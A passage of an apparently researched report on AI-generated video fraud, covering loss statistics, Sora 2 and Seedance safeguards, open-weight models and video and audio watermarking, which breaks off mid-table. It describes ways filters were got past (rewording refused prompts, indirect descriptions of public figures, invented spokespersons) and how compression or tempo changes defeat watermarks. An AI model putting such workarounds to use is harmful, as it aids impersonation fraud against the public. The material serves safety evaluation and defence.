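The FBI's report on internet crime in 2025 was its first to count AI-related complaints. It recorded 22,364 of them, with losses of US$893 million, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). Older adults accounted for US$352 million of those losses, according to AARP, an American organisation for older people. Investment fraud made up US$632 million, about 7% of the US$8.6 billion that Americans reported losing to investment fraud of all kinds, based on figures in iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*.

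These totals cover much more than fabricated video. The FBI's examples include fake social media profiles, cloned voices and forged identity documents. According to PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*, the FBI counts complaints that "contained references to" AI. The totals may therefore miss complaints from victims who never realised that a video was fake, and include complaints from people who wrongly suspected AI. The FBI warns that the figures may be too low.

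Estimates of the unreported losses rest on thin evidence. The Consumer Federation of America, a campaign group, puts the real cost of online crime to Americans in 2025 at US$148.2 billion, over seven times the reported losses, and the share due to AI at US$6.3 billion, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). The AI estimate is almost exactly seven times the FBI's figure of US$893 million, so it looks like the FBI's number scaled up by the general rate of under-reporting. That would make it a poor guide to AI fraud in particular.

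Canada has no comparable figure. Canadians reported losing $704 million to fraud in 2025, half of it to investment schemes, according to Money.ca. But a spokesman for the Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre told The Record (2025), a Quebec newspaper, that the centre had no data on the Carney clips or on deepfakes in general. The Bit Gazette's *AI-generated video of Canada's prime minister* nonetheless attributes more than $1.2 billion in losses since 2022 to deepfake investment scams. Investment fraud of every kind, at about $350 million a year, would add up to roughly that much, so the article probably counted all of it as deepfake fraud. The centre estimates that victims report only 5% to 10% of fraud, according to OMERS, an Ontario pension fund.

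The totals in incident databases reflect news coverage more than the number of clips. The AI Incident Database opened its entry on Skene in June 2026, eleven months after she saw the advertisement, and based it on two local news reports. It also groups similar cases under the first one reported, so a thousand copies of an advertisement could add a single incident. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects news reports automatically. The monitor also has an entry on Skene, *AI Deepfake Crypto Scam Defrauds Ontario Senior of $900,000* (2026), so adding the two databases' totals together would count her case twice.

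Even a complete record of news stories would be a biased sample of fabricated clips. A clip usually becomes a known case only after someone recognises it as fake and tells others, so the fakes that fooled everybody are missing. Clips of famous people are over-represented because they are easier to check. Fact-checkers could compare the Carney clip with his address of 27 March, but a clip of a private person may have no public original. Large losses also attract reporters. The average AI-related complaint to the FBI involved about US$40,000, a small fraction of what Skene lost.

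The advertising records that could correct for this are incomplete. Meta's public ad library gives view counts only for ads about politics or social issues, and most of the Carney ads were not filed under either category. Meta also deletes the library entry when it takes down a non-political ad. Lavigne and colleagues therefore had to rely on tips and keyword searches. In their survey of 2,656 Canadians, about a quarter said they had seen a post or website imitating a news outlet in the past month, but the question covered fake articles as well as fake video.

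*The Deepfakes We Missed* (Shaina Raza, 2026), as summarised by SmarterArticles, draws on five kinds of data, including FBI complaints, the AI Incident Database and surveys of victims. Raza concluded that the expected surge in political deepfakes around the 2024 elections did not happen. The harms that grew were sexual images made by victims' peers, fraud with cloned voices and synthetic identities, and manipulated material sent through encrypted messages. Yet about 71% of detection research dealt with face swaps of public figures. The finding about elections is plausible, but a small clip aimed at one town's voters would leave little trace in those sources.

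### How the clips were made

Few reports establish which technique a maker used, and clips made wholly from text are a minority of those where the technique is known.

| Clip | Technique | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Carney phasing out older vehicles, April 2025 | Real footage with a cloned voice | The post named Fish Audio, and DFRLab identified the original speech |
| Carney in a fake CBC article, April 2025 | Alteration of real footage | Lavigne and colleagues traced it to a CBC clip on TikTok |
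| Carney ads that Skene and Friesen saw, 2025 | Unknown | The reports name no tool |
| MrBeast, Guelph | Cloned voice and a video likeness, tool unknown | Police account |
| Altman in Sora clips, October 2025 | Generated from text, with Altman's permission to use his likeness | The clips appeared in the Sora app |
| Altman on the Muse call, November 2026 | AI generation, tool unknown | Meta says the post has an AI label |

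Clips from OpenAI's Sora app are the clearest examples of fabricated video made from text. The app's most popular early clip was fake surveillance footage of Sam Altman stealing graphics cards, according to PC Gamer's *Apparently the most popular clip on OpenAI's new AI video app Sora*. ForkLog's *Users Flood Sora with Sam Altman Deepfakes* describes another in which he stands in a factory full of pigs and asks, "Are my piglets happy with their slop?" Users also made clips of dead public figures, and OpenAI paused those of Martin Luther King Jr. in October 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2*. The clip of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt is only a partial example, because its maker may have supplied footage as well as text.

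The Carney clips whose technique is known date from April 2025, a month before Google introduced Veo 3. Generators have improved so much since then that these clips are poor evidence about current fraud. The advertisement Skene saw in July 2025 could have come from either method. The evidence that the telephone scams used cloned voices is weaker still, because a frightened relative on a bad line may mistake an ordinary impersonator for a son or brother.

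### Cheaper ways to get the same result

Many of these schemes could have worked without AI-generated video. Lavigne and colleagues found seven deepfake videos in a campaign that involved more than 40 Facebook pages, and much of the rest consisted of fake news articles. The fraudsters copied the look of CBC's website and loaded the design from shared addresses, so they could publish the same article on many sites. One fake CBC article took its title, picture style and quotations largely from a real Calgary Herald column. Readers who searched for the quotations would find them, which could make the fake article more believable.

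A false claim can also spread without the fabricated clip it came from. After the clip about older vehicles appeared, two TikTok commentators with large followings told their viewers about the supposed rule without showing the clip. Their videos drew nearly 4 million and 2.7 million views, together about as many as the original TikTok clip and the two most popular X posts that shared it. Fact-checkers had already exposed the clip, but the commentators' videos contained no fabricated footage for a detector to examine.

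The FBI's figures fit the same pattern, with about 93% of reported losses to investment fraud coming from complaints not counted as AI-related. Some of those victims must have seen AI material without knowing it, but such cases would have to account for a large share of the losses to reverse the proportion. Friesen's larger loss followed months of friendly conversation, a method much older than generated video.

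Fraudsters still seem to think video is worth the trouble. Lavigne and colleagues noticed that the advertisements relied increasingly on clips that looked like real news as the campaign went on. Friesen and Phaneuf both said they had believed what they saw. Researchers could test whether video persuades more people by running the same false offer as an article and as a video and comparing how many people respond, but the available counts do not allow that comparison. The counts support the claim that cheap fakes are at least as common as fabricated video in this kind of fraud, but they do not show that cheap fakes persuade people equally well.

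Fraudsters can also combine deepfake videos with other material. In December 2024 the Central Bank of Ireland warned about Quantum AI, one of the platforms that the Carney advertisements later promoted. The bank said the scheme used deepfake videos, fake newspaper articles and photographs of well-known people.

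## Controls inside the generator: filters, identity blocks and consent

The developer of a video generator can act before a fabricated clip exists by controlling what the model learns, who can use it, which requests it blocks and whether a person must agree before it shows their face. Some developers use most of these controls, and others use almost none.

### Safeguards in research papers

Researchers who publish a new generation method can recommend a watermark, limit access to vetted users, keep logs of what people make, or write a licence that forbids depicting people without their consent. These recommendations have no effect unless someone carries them out. Logging is possible only if someone runs the generator as a service, and a licence restrains only people who intend to obey it.

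Some papers recommend no safeguards. In the main text of *Baton*, the system that plans picture and sound together, Tu and colleagues discuss speed, memory use and conversations between several speakers but propose no safeguard against misuse. *OMG-Avatar* (Ren, Liu and Hoi, 2026) describes a system that builds a movable head and shoulders from one photograph in 0.2 seconds, then makes the head copy the expressions and movements of a person in another video. No step in the method checks whose photograph it is. Ren and colleagues already use face-recognition software to score how well the animated face matches the original photograph, and a service could use the same software to screen uploads.

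Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, searched the technical reports and licences of ten popular families of open-weight video models for safeguards against sexual deepfakes. The most common safeguard was licence terms, which five of the ten had. One report mentioned, in a single sentence, filtering sexual material out of the training data, and another described testing the model for sexual content. None mentioned releasing the model in stages or altering it after training to suppress harmful abilities. Kamachee and colleagues wrote to all ten developers and received one brief reply. They consider licence terms effectively unenforceable once people can download a model.

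### The checks in Sora 2

OpenAI ran its Sora 2 generator on its own servers, where it could check every request. The model's system card, a developer's account of its risks and safeguards, describes several layers of checks in place at its launch in September 2025. Someone who asked for the mayor's clip would have encountered them in the following order.

Before Sora made anything, classifiers, which are programs that sort content into categories, checked whether the prompt was allowed or forbidden. If one flagged the text or an attached picture, Sora refused the request. The mayor's line, "The tap water is not safe tonight", is hard to classify because a genuine warning would use the same words. OpenAI acknowledges that some deceptive content is "highly contextual and not easily detectable by classifiers".

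Sora did not accept text requests for videos of public figures, and it blocked videos of any real person who had not consented. OpenAI also restricted uploads of video and of pictures that showed a realistic person. The system card does not define a public figure, which leaves a gap for people such as a mayor little known outside the town, whose name or face a filter may not recognise. The upload restrictions made this gap less serious, because a forger had few ways to give Sora a face it had not already learned.

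The exception to the identity rule was the cameo feature, later renamed characters, which relied on capturing people's consent. People who had recorded themselves for it chose which other users could generate them and could withdraw permission at any time, according to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026). They could see, delete or report any video that included them, even another user's draft. They could also turn on stricter limits, for example against embarrassing situations.

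This kind of permission lets someone else use a person's face and voice without that person approving the words. If a mayor let the town's press officer use the mayor's character, the mayor would learn what the officer had made it say only after Sora had generated the video. Deleting the video would not remove copies that people had already downloaded.

After Sora generated a video, other programs determined whether to release it. One was a reasoning model that OpenAI had trained to apply its content policies. These programs examined frames from the video, a text description of the scene and a transcript of the speech. A transcript contains the words but not the voice, so it can make a threat or a sales pitch easier to detect than an imitated voice. When a video included a real person, additional classifiers checked for nudity, graphic violence and content that could serve "certain fraudulent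 purposes".

If a clip got past these controls, users could report it in the app. OpenAI combined automated checks with human review to find patterns of misuse, and it could remove content or penalise an account. It told users about these decisions and let them respond. The card also lists the marks of origin that Sora attached to its videos, which help only after a clip has left the app.

### OpenAI's measurements

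OpenAI tested the checks with thousands of prompts from red-teaming, in which testers try to get a system to break its rules. It ran the prompts through a version of the model that did not refuse requests, graded the resulting videos, and measured how well the production checks separated forbidden videos from harmless ones. The table gives the results.

| Category | Forbidden content blocked | Harmless content allowed |
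|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 99.70% | 94.60% |
| Sexual content with a real person's likeness | 98.40% | 97.60% |
| Extremism and hate | 96.82% | 99.11% |
| Sexual content, no real person's likeness | 96.04% | 96.20% |
| Forbidden political persuasion | 95.52% | 98.67% |
| Violence and gore | 95.10% | 97.00% |

For political persuasion, the checks had a recall of 95.52% and a false positive rate of 1.33%. None of the six categories covers non-sexual impersonation, such as a fake video of Mark Carney selling a cryptocurrency scheme. The mayor's water warning would count as political persuasion only under a broad definition. The company's policies prohibited misleading people through impersonation, but the card gives no figure for how often OpenAI's software enforced that rule.

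Even a recall above 95% leaves room for a persistent user. Suppose that the checks block each attempt with probability 0.9552 and that the attempts are independent, so that one result has no effect on the next. The chance that at least one of twenty attempts succeeds is:

1 − 0.9552²⁰ ≈ 0.60

After 16 attempts, the user would already have a better than even chance of success.

The assumption that attempts are independent is doubtful, however. The checks may always miss certain kinds of video and always catch the rest. Someone who repeated one request would then succeed on every attempt or on none, and the chance of any success would stay at 4.48% however often they tried. A user who learns from each refusal and rewords the request might do better than 60%, but OpenAI might suspend the account before the twentieth attempt. The figures also cover only the scan of finished videos, and a real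 request would have to pass the prompt check as well.

OpenAI adjusted its filters based on red-teaming, and the card does not state whether the test prompts were kept separate from the prompts used for those adjustments. If the two sets overlapped, the filters would probably do worse on new requests than the table suggests.

### What got through after launch

In *OpenAI's Sora*, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2025) describe an outside test they ran for NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims in the news. In mid-October 2025 they took the 20 false claims that had most recently spread online, leaving out six about named public officials because Sora had a rule against depicting public figures. They typed each claim into Sora as a plain statement and, if Sora refused, tried up to two other wordings.

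Sora produced a video for 11 of the 20 claims on the first attempt and for 16 within three attempts. If every attempt had an independent 55% chance of success, Sora would have produced videos for about 18. The shortfall is too small to prove anything in a sample of 20, but it is what one would expect if Sora refused some claims regardless of wording. Rubinson and Chomnalez could not explain why Sora refused the other four, which included a false link between vaccines and cancer.

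The 80% success rate in NewsGuard's test and the 95.52% in OpenAI's table can both be correct. OpenAI measured how often its checks caught videos that its graders had judged forbidden, and many of NewsGuard's false claims may never have counted as forbidden. The test does show that filters can let most false news reports through even when a policy forbids misleading people. An OpenAI spokesperson told NewsGuard that the company acts when it detects misuse.

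Most of the 16 videos showed an invented newsreader delivering the false claim. In another, an invented Coca-Cola spokesperson announced that the company was dropping its sponsorship of the Super Bowl, which it does not sponsor. An identity rule can't stop such clips because they contain no real person's likeness. If Sora stopped a forger from showing the mayor, the forger could show an invented spokesperson for the town's water company instead, and residents might still stop drinking the water.

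The rule on public figures held up better. Sora refused prompts that named Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. On 10 October it generated a man resembling him from an indirect description, but the same prompt failed on several accounts on 15 and 16 October. OpenAI may have tightened the filter, or the difference may be due to chance. Indirect descriptions of Donald Trump and Elon Musk also failed.

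Reality Defender, a company that sells deepfake detection, had more success than those testers. It made deepfakes on Sora within a day of the app's release, using what the *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR) calls "more sophisticated methods". The company has a commercial reason to publicise such a result, but the speed suggests that a skilled attacker could find a weakness quickly.

Dead public figures such as Martin Luther King Jr. cannot record consent or report a video, and OpenAI paused clips of him only after they had circulated. According to *The Repost #07* (2025), a newsletter from RMIT University in Australia, many of Sora's rules were inadequate or came only after the damage was done. It cites misinformation researchers who told the Guardian that they had generated videos of bomb scares and mass shootings despite Sora's ban on content that promotes violence.

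Consent capture also protects people only within the service that uses it. According to a critique published by the Business & Human Rights Centre, which in December 2025 invited OpenAI to respond to allegations about Sora, such controls are insufficient when ordinary people cannot find or challenge misuse of their likeness across the web. A mayor with a Sora character could review every Sora clip that used it and still not know about a clip made with another company's generator.

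### Uploaded photographs and the end of Sora

By March 2026 OpenAI had relaxed its restriction on pictures of people. Users could turn uploaded photographs of family and friends into videos after declaring that they had the right to use the pictures and that the people shown had agreed. OpenAI applied stricter filters to these videos than to those made with characters, and still stricter ones if the photograph showed a child or someone who looked young.

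Consent capture required the person in the video to make a recording, but after the change a user could upload a photograph and only had to make a promise. A forger willing to fabricate a mayor's statement will also make a false promise. That promise may still help OpenAI justify closing an account or help a court establish bad faith. To stop the clip itself, OpenAI depended on its filters and its continuing block on public figures, and the block was least likely to recognise people known only locally.

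OpenAI had little time to learn how the new rule worked, because in late March it announced that it would close Sora, and the product ended on 26 April 2026. *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the closure to the amount of computing power Sora used. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, in the AI newsletter The Batch, cites reports that OpenAI moved that computing power to coding and business products. Daily users had fallen from about a million at launch to under 500,000, and the service cost an estimated $1 million a day to run. The Next Web's *ByteDance adds watermarking and IP guardrails to Seedance 2.0* (2026) adds that a licensing deal with Disney had collapsed.

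Safety is not among the reasons given in these accounts, so the closure is not evidence that the safeguards had failed. But it did end the system that let people review clips of themselves and withdraw permission.

### Seedance and the complaints that changed it

ByteDance opened a trial of Seedance 2.0 on its Chinese AI service Jimeng in February 2026. Two days later, the technology influencer Pan Tianhong posted a video in which the tool recreated his voice, his office and a view of him from behind, all from a single photograph. He called the results "terrifying", according to Sixth Tone's *Viral Deepfake Demo Prompts ByteDance to Limit New AI Video Tool*.

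A photograph does not contain a voice, and the voices that TAVID predicts from faces do not closely match the real ones. A recognisable copy of Pan's voice therefore suggests that Seedance had learned it from videos he had published, and that his face worked like a famous name in a prompt. ByteDance has not disclosed its training data, so this remains a guess. If it is right, a check on uploaded voice samples would not have protected him, because nobody uploaded one.

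ByteDance restricted Seedance within three days of its release. A Jimeng employee told Chinese media that Seedance would limit the use of real people as reference material. The service began to block uploads of celebrities' faces and required users to verify their identity before generating videos of themselves. This links a face to the account holder, whereas Sora's original system let people share their likeness with chosen users.

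In response to the clip of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt, six major studios sent letters demanding that ByteDance block clips based on their films and stop training on copyrighted material. The second demand goes further, because an output filter doesn't change what the model has learned. Screen Daily quotes a letter in which Paramount called it "self-evident" that ByteDance had trained its tools on Paramount's property. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA objected to the use of its members' likenesses. ByteDance promised stronger safeguards against the unauthorised use of "intellectual property and likeness".

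In late March, after working with an outside red-teaming partner, ByteDance began offering Seedance 2.0 outside China through its video editor CapCut. The first release covered paying users in seven countries, including Brazil, Mexico and Indonesia, but not the United States. The CapCut version blocked users from generating video from any image or video that contained a real face. This rule is easier to enforce than a ban on particular people because the software does not have to identify whose face it is. But it also stops people from using their own faces, so the mayor's office could not have used it to make a genuine announcement from the mayor's photograph.

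The Next Web reported that testers could still use creative prompts to get characters that evoked a real person without exactly reproducing them. Blocking face uploads has no effect on such prompts, because they contain only text. Other companies also sold access to Seedance 2.0 through their own services, and *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* noted that it was unclear whether CapCut's protections extended to them. A filter built into one app does not restrict people who use the same model through another.

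Seedance 2.5 followed on 31 July 2026. It makes clips of up to 30 seconds and accepts up to 30 images, 10 video clips and 10 audio clips as references per request, according to ByteDance's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026). Seedance 2.0 accepted nine images, three videos and three audio clips. For a service that checks uploads for real people, each additional reference is another file that could contain a likeness.

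Two weeks later ByteDance and the Motion Picture Association, which represents the major studios, announced an agreement on safeguards. Knapp (2026) reported in *MPA and ByteDance Introduce AI Guardrails to Protect Intellectual Property on TikTok* that it covered TikTok, CapCut and ByteDance's Dreamina service, but that the parties gave few details. TechNode's *ByteDance adds AI guardrails after MPA copyright dispute* (2026) presents the new safeguards as a result of the dispute with the studios.

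In a test reported that August, Seedance 2.5 blocked attempts to generate Cruise, Pitt and other Hollywood content, according to *Seedance 2.5 начал блокировать создание дипфейков Круза и Питта*, an article on the Russian gaming site PlayGround.ru. This is an improvement on February, when the clip of the two actors spread worldwide. But the test covered the people and characters that rights holders had complained about most loudly. The agreement concerns film and television properties, so it protects actors largely as a side effect and offers no specific protection to a mayor or a schoolteacher.

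### Looser rules at Google and xAI

Google has moved in the opposite direction. Its Gemini chatbot was one of the most restrictive systems in tests by the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University. With a new image generator in October 2025, Google began to allow realistic pictures of figures such as Joe Biden and Donald Trump, CJR reported. This change concerned still images, and Google's video models may treat requests that name a politician differently. But many video generators can animate a still image, so a picture made under one company's loose rule can become a reference image in another company's tool.

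Elon Musk's company xAI chose to let its Grok Imagine video generator produce sexual content, which Kamachee and colleagues describe as fairly unusual among leading models that companies host themselves. In late December 2025, users began using Grok's image editor on a large scale to make sexual pictures of people without their consent. Grok generated up to 7,751 sexualised images in an hour. Because the model was not open-weight, xAI could have blocked these requests at any time.

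### When anyone can download the model

A developer that publishes a model's parameters gives up most of the controls that OpenAI and ByteDance used. Users can switch off a bundled filter, and the developer has no accounts to suspend and receives no reports. Users can also train the model further on pictures of one person. DreamBooth, a technique from 2022, needed only three to five images, so a private person can become as easy to generate as a celebrity.

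Two image generators released in 2022 allow a rough comparison of the two approaches. OpenAI kept DALL-E 2 on its own servers, removed sexual material from the training data, blocked celebrities' names in prompts and checked the finished pictures. Researchers later found ways past some of these filters, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that people used DALL-E 2 at scale to make sexual images of particular individuals. Stability AI published the parameters of Stable Diffusion with a filter that users could easily disable, and adapted versions of that model became leading tools for making sexual images of particular individuals.

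Users find it harder to restore what a developer removes before release. Stability AI trained the first versions of Stable Diffusion on loosely filtered web data, then filtered adult content out of the data for version 2. On Civitai, a model-sharing site, Kamachee and colleagues found 37,075 adapted models tagged as sexual for the first versions and only 186 for version 2.

That comparison exaggerates the effect of filtering, because version 2 was unpopular for every purpose. The ratio of sexual to other adapted models fell much less, from 0.49 to 0.20, and Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that changes to the model's design may have contributed. But the filter may have caused some of the unpopularity, since users complained that version 2 was poor at sexual content, and one of them added that it was poor at celebrities too.

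Filtering training data is less promising against invented speech than against sexual imagery. A developer can remove sexual material and still have a useful general-purpose video model, but it has to keep footage of people talking to the camera because many customers want to generate such videos. Leaving out names and footage of prominent people would not stop someone from training the published model on a few pictures of a mayor.

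Sites that distribute models can also restrict them. In May 2025 Civitai banned models designed to recreate real people, after new regulations and pressure from payment companies. Users then organised to save more than 5,000 of them and upload them to Hugging Face, where some stayed available for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them. The ban still made the largest collection of these models harder to find.

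One objection, which Kamachee and colleagues call the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument, is that if capable models without safeguards are already available, one more developer's safeguards may seem pointless, because a determined user will choose a different model. Hany Farid, a specialist in synthetic media at the University of California, Berkeley, nonetheless told 404 Media that video generators need filters on both prompts and outputs, and cited DALL-E's filters as a good example.

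Kamachee and colleagues reply that most people are not determined. They cite Smith (2023), who found that removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%, although copies remained available to anyone willing to search. Many of those who make sexual deepfakes are teenagers with little technical skill, and a modest obstacle may stop them. People also build guides, tools and adapted models around the first systems that work, so the early choices of a few developers can influence what thousands of later users do. In the communities that Kamachee and colleagues studied, a handful of model families accounted for most of the sexual material.

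The reply is persuasive for casual misuse by people such as a pupil who wants to embarrass a teacher or a neighbour who wants to mock the mayor. They are likely to use whichever app is already on their phone and may give up if it blocks the request. The reply is weaker for organised fraud. The people behind the Carney advertisements copied news websites, bought advertising and replaced the pages that Meta took down, so they would probably take the trouble to install a model. A fraudster who switches to an open-weight model also loses less realism than before.

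## Watermarks in picture and sound

If the filters fail, a watermark can still let a platform, a reporter or a resident find out later that a generator made the mayor's clip. Signed records attached to the file serve a similar purpose but are easier to lose. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025), which describes Google's watermark for pictures, reports that software often strips such records by accident. A watermark is part of the picture or sound, so it is copied along with them.

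### Marks that viewers can see

Viewers can read a visible mark, such as a logo in the corner, without special software, but it helps only if they notice it and know what it means. The fake Mark Carney announcement about older vehicles carried the name of the voice tool Fish Audio, and some commenters still believed it.

Visible marks are also easy to defeat. Anyone can crop out a corner logo or cover it with a caption, and editing software can fill in the area behind it. A mark across the speaker's face would resist cropping but spoil the video for honest users. Gowal and colleagues consider visible marks ineffective now that neural networks can remove them.

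### How a hidden mark works

An imperceptible watermark carries a payload, a string of bits that might identify the company or model that made the clip. After the generator finishes the mayor's clip, a neural network called an encoder writes the payload into the frames as slight changes. Someone then crops the clip for a phone screen, a platform compresses it, and another user downloads and reposts it. A second network, the decoder, estimates each bit of the payload from the altered clip, without the original. A statistical test then counts how many of the estimated bits match the company's payload.

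Developers train the encoder and decoder together. For plain detection, Gowal and colleagues write the goal as minimising the average of

ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), +1) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), −1), subject to d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

Here x is a picture, f is the encoder, τ is a random alteration such as compression, and g is the decoder, which should output +1 for marked pictures and −1 for unmarked ones. The penalty ℓ is high when the decoder is wrong. The condition on the right keeps the visible difference d between the marked and unmarked pictures within a small amount ε. Because training includes these alterations, the encoder learns to put the signal where it will survive them.

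A stronger signal survives more damage, and a longer payload carries more information, but both make the mark easier to see. Compression is a particular problem because it discards detail that viewers will not miss, which is often where an invisible mark is hidden.

### The matching test

Suppose the payload has 32 bits and the company counts a clip as marked if at least 28 of them match. The decoder produces 32 guesses even for a genuine recording that has no mark, and each guess matches by luck with probability one half. The number of ways to get 28 or more matches is

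C(32,28) + C(32,29) + C(32,30) + C(32,31) + C(32,32) = 35,960 + 4,960 + 496 + 32 + 1 = 41,449

There are 2³² equally likely outcomes, so an unmarked clip passes the test by chance with probability 41,449/2³², or about 1 in 100,000. The test would wrongly flag about ten of the 999,000 genuine clips in the earlier example, compared with 9,990 for the hypothetical forensic detector.

For a marked clip, let p be the probability that each bit survives the journey. The clip passes with probability

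P = Σ C(32,k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)³²⁻ᵏ, summed over k from 28 to 32

The test catches about 79% of marked clips if p is 0.9, but about 7% if p falls to 0.75, although three quarters of the payload is still there. The table compares this test with the two settings that *VideoMarkBench* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses for payloads of 32 and 96 bits.

| Clip | 28 of 32 bits | 27 of 32 bits | 67 of 96 bits |
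|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | about 1 in 100,000 pass | about 1 in 18,000 pass | under 1 in 10,000 pass |
| Marked, each bit survives with probability 0.75 | 7% pass | 15% pass | 90% pass |
| Marked, each bit survives with probability 0.9 | 79% pass | 91% pass | over 99.9% pass |

The longer payload tolerates far more damage because the proportion that matches by chance varies less over 96 bits, so a lower proportion of matches is enough to rule out chance. In practice the advantage is smaller than the table suggests, because an encoder hiding 96 bits at the same visibility has less room for each one.

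The calculation for marked clips assumes that the bits fail independently, but heavy compression tends to damage the whole payload at once, so some clips keep nearly every bit and others lose most of them. The figure for unmarked clips is an average over all the payloads the company might have picked at random, but the company picks one and keeps it. If the decoder tends to produce certain bits from ordinary footage and the chosen payload resembles them, false matches will be more common than the formula predicts.

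For that reason, measured error rates are more reliable than calculated ones. Gowal and colleagues warn that simulated false positive rates can be misleading, so they use large sets of unmarked pictures instead. Jiang and colleagues found no false positives among 1,000 real videos, but a sample of that size can only show that the rate is probably below about 0.3%.

A company might also want the payload to identify the user who requested the clip. With a million users, each with a random 32-bit payload, the test would have to compare each clip with a million payloads. If each comparison had a false-match rate of 1 in 100,000, an unmarked clip would match about ten users by chance. Tracing a clip to a person therefore requires a longer payload or a separate test that first checks for a mark. For SynthID-Image, Google trained detection and payload reading as separate tasks.

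### Marks added afterwards and marks set at the start

Video Seal is an open watermark for video that is added after generation. Its encoder marks frames at fixed intervals and spreads each change to the neighbouring frames. The decoder reads every frame, and the test averages the share of matching bits across the clip.

Other methods set the mark before any picture exists. The random noise from which a diffusion model starts consists of numbers drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. VideoShield hides its payload in the signs of these numbers. Yang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *SKeDA*, describe a similar method and show why it need not affect quality. They scramble the payload with a secret key so that zeros and ones are equally common, then draw each starting number from the lower half of the bell curve for a 0 and from the upper half for a 1. The overall distribution of a starting number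 α is

p(α) = ½ p(α|0) + ½ p(α|1) = f(α)

where f is the ordinary bell curve. The noise therefore has the usual distribution, and the generator turns it into video as it normally would. To read the mark, software runs the generation process backwards from the finished video, estimates the starting noise and checks the signs.

Earlier methods of this kind scrambled each frame with a different key sequence. If a platform dropped one frame, every later frame was matched to the wrong sequence and the payload became unreadable. SKeDA instead shuffles a single sequence to make the key for every frame, so the decoder can combine evidence across frames even when some are missing or out of order. It also weights frames according to how much they differ from their neighbours. Yang and colleagues report that this improves robustness to H.264 and H.265, two common video compression formats, by 5% to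 20% over mainstream methods.

Jiang and colleagues concluded that VideoShield harms picture quality. It scored 7.9 decibels on a standard measure of similarity to the unmarked video, compared with about 38 for Video Seal. That comparison is unfair to VideoShield, which changes the starting noise and so produces a different video that may look just as good. *VideoMark* (2025), which describes a rival method, provides a better check because its tests scored each video's quality without comparing it to an unmarked version. For videos made from a reference image, VideoShield's average score was only 0.032 below Video Seal's.

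The greater drawback is the computing time and model access needed to read the mark. Jiang and colleagues needed 10.9 seconds to check one video for VideoShield's mark and 0.046 seconds for Video Seal's. At those speeds, one processor would take about 126 days to check a million clips for VideoShield's mark and 13 hours for Video Seal's. Reading VideoShield's mark also requires access to the generator, so a platform would need every company's model to check for every company's mark.

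Gowal and colleagues explain that Google chose to add its watermark after generation so that one encoder can serve all its current and future models and one detector can check their output. They accept that this slightly degrades the picture. They expect platforms to run detectors far more often than generators run encoders, so the detector's speed matters most.

Neither approach offers much protection if the developer publishes the model, because users who run it themselves can skip an encoder that works on finished video and can supply their own starting noise.

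### Marks in speech

When a clip's voice and picture come from different companies, each company may have watermarked its part. A watermark in the speech can remain in the soundtrack whatever picture someone puts over it.

AudioSeal, from researchers at Meta, is a watermark for detecting cloned speech. *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking* (2024) explains that earlier speech watermarks applied to a whole recording and could miss a short synthetic passage inside a long genuine one. AudioSeal's detector gives a result for every moment of the recording. If someone inserted a cloned "not" into a real speech by the mayor, the detector could locate that word if the cloning tool had watermarked it. AudioSeal can also carry a payload that names the model.

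*Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) describes the training in more detail. The developers used a penalty based on auditory masking, the tendency of a loud sound to hide a quieter one near it, to place the mark where listeners are least likely to hear it. The detector processes a recording in a single pass and runs up to a hundred times faster than earlier ones, which makes it practical to check live audio.

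AudioSeal's developers report near-perfect detection after a wide range of edits, but a different group later tested it and found detection less reliable after a change of tempo.

### Marking the genuine recording

*LAVA* (Zeng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) marks genuine footage before publication, rather than marking generated video as is usual, and treats a gap in the mark as a sign of tampering. It puts separate marks in the picture and the sound. A face swap destroys the mark in the picture and a cloned voice replaces the marked sound, so the pattern of gaps shows which kind of tampering occurred and when.

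Ordinary processing can also destroy a mark. Zeng and colleagues measured performance by average precision, which is 1 when the software ranks every altered frame above every genuine one. On 500 groups of videos, the picture mark alone scored 1.000 on clean files and 0.453 after compression. AudioSeal, which they used for the sound, still scored 0.999 after compression. But its score fell to 0.131 when they slowed the audio by 5%, and returned to 0.999 when they restored the original speed.

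LAVA first corrects the tempo of the sound. If the picture mark is missing throughout the clip, LAVA ignores it and relies on the sound, because tampering usually affects part of a clip and heavy compression affects all of it. The combined system scored 0.999 after compression, but 0.504 when Zeng and colleagues compressed the picture, shifted the sound by half a second and changed its tempo all at once.

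Some of the results are best cases. Zeng and colleagues realigned picture and sound by choosing the shift that scored best against the correct answers, which a platform would not have. They suggest replacing this step with automatic alignment. On one test set, accuracy in identifying the type of tampering fell from 100% to 50% after compression.

LAVA suits fakes that alter a real recording, such as the Carney clip that put a cloned voice over his 27 March address. If the original broadcast had carried marks in both picture and sound, the picture would have kept its mark and the new voice would have had none. LAVA is much less useful against a wholly generated scene such as the mayor's clip, which has no original. A missing mark doesn't show that a clip is fake until most genuine footage carries one.

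### What ordinary handling does to a mark

Jiang and colleagues ran the broadest of these tests of video marks. They generated 1,350 videos with three models, including an early version of Sora, and compared Video Seal and VideoShield with two older methods. The older methods were REVMark, which marks groups of eight frames together, and StegaStamp, an image watermark that they applied to each frame separately. All four methods detected nearly every unaltered marked video, but they differed in which alterations they withstood.

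| Method | When it adds the mark | Main weaknesses | Time to read one video |
|---|---|---|---|
| REVMark | After generation | Cropping and compression | 0.021 seconds |
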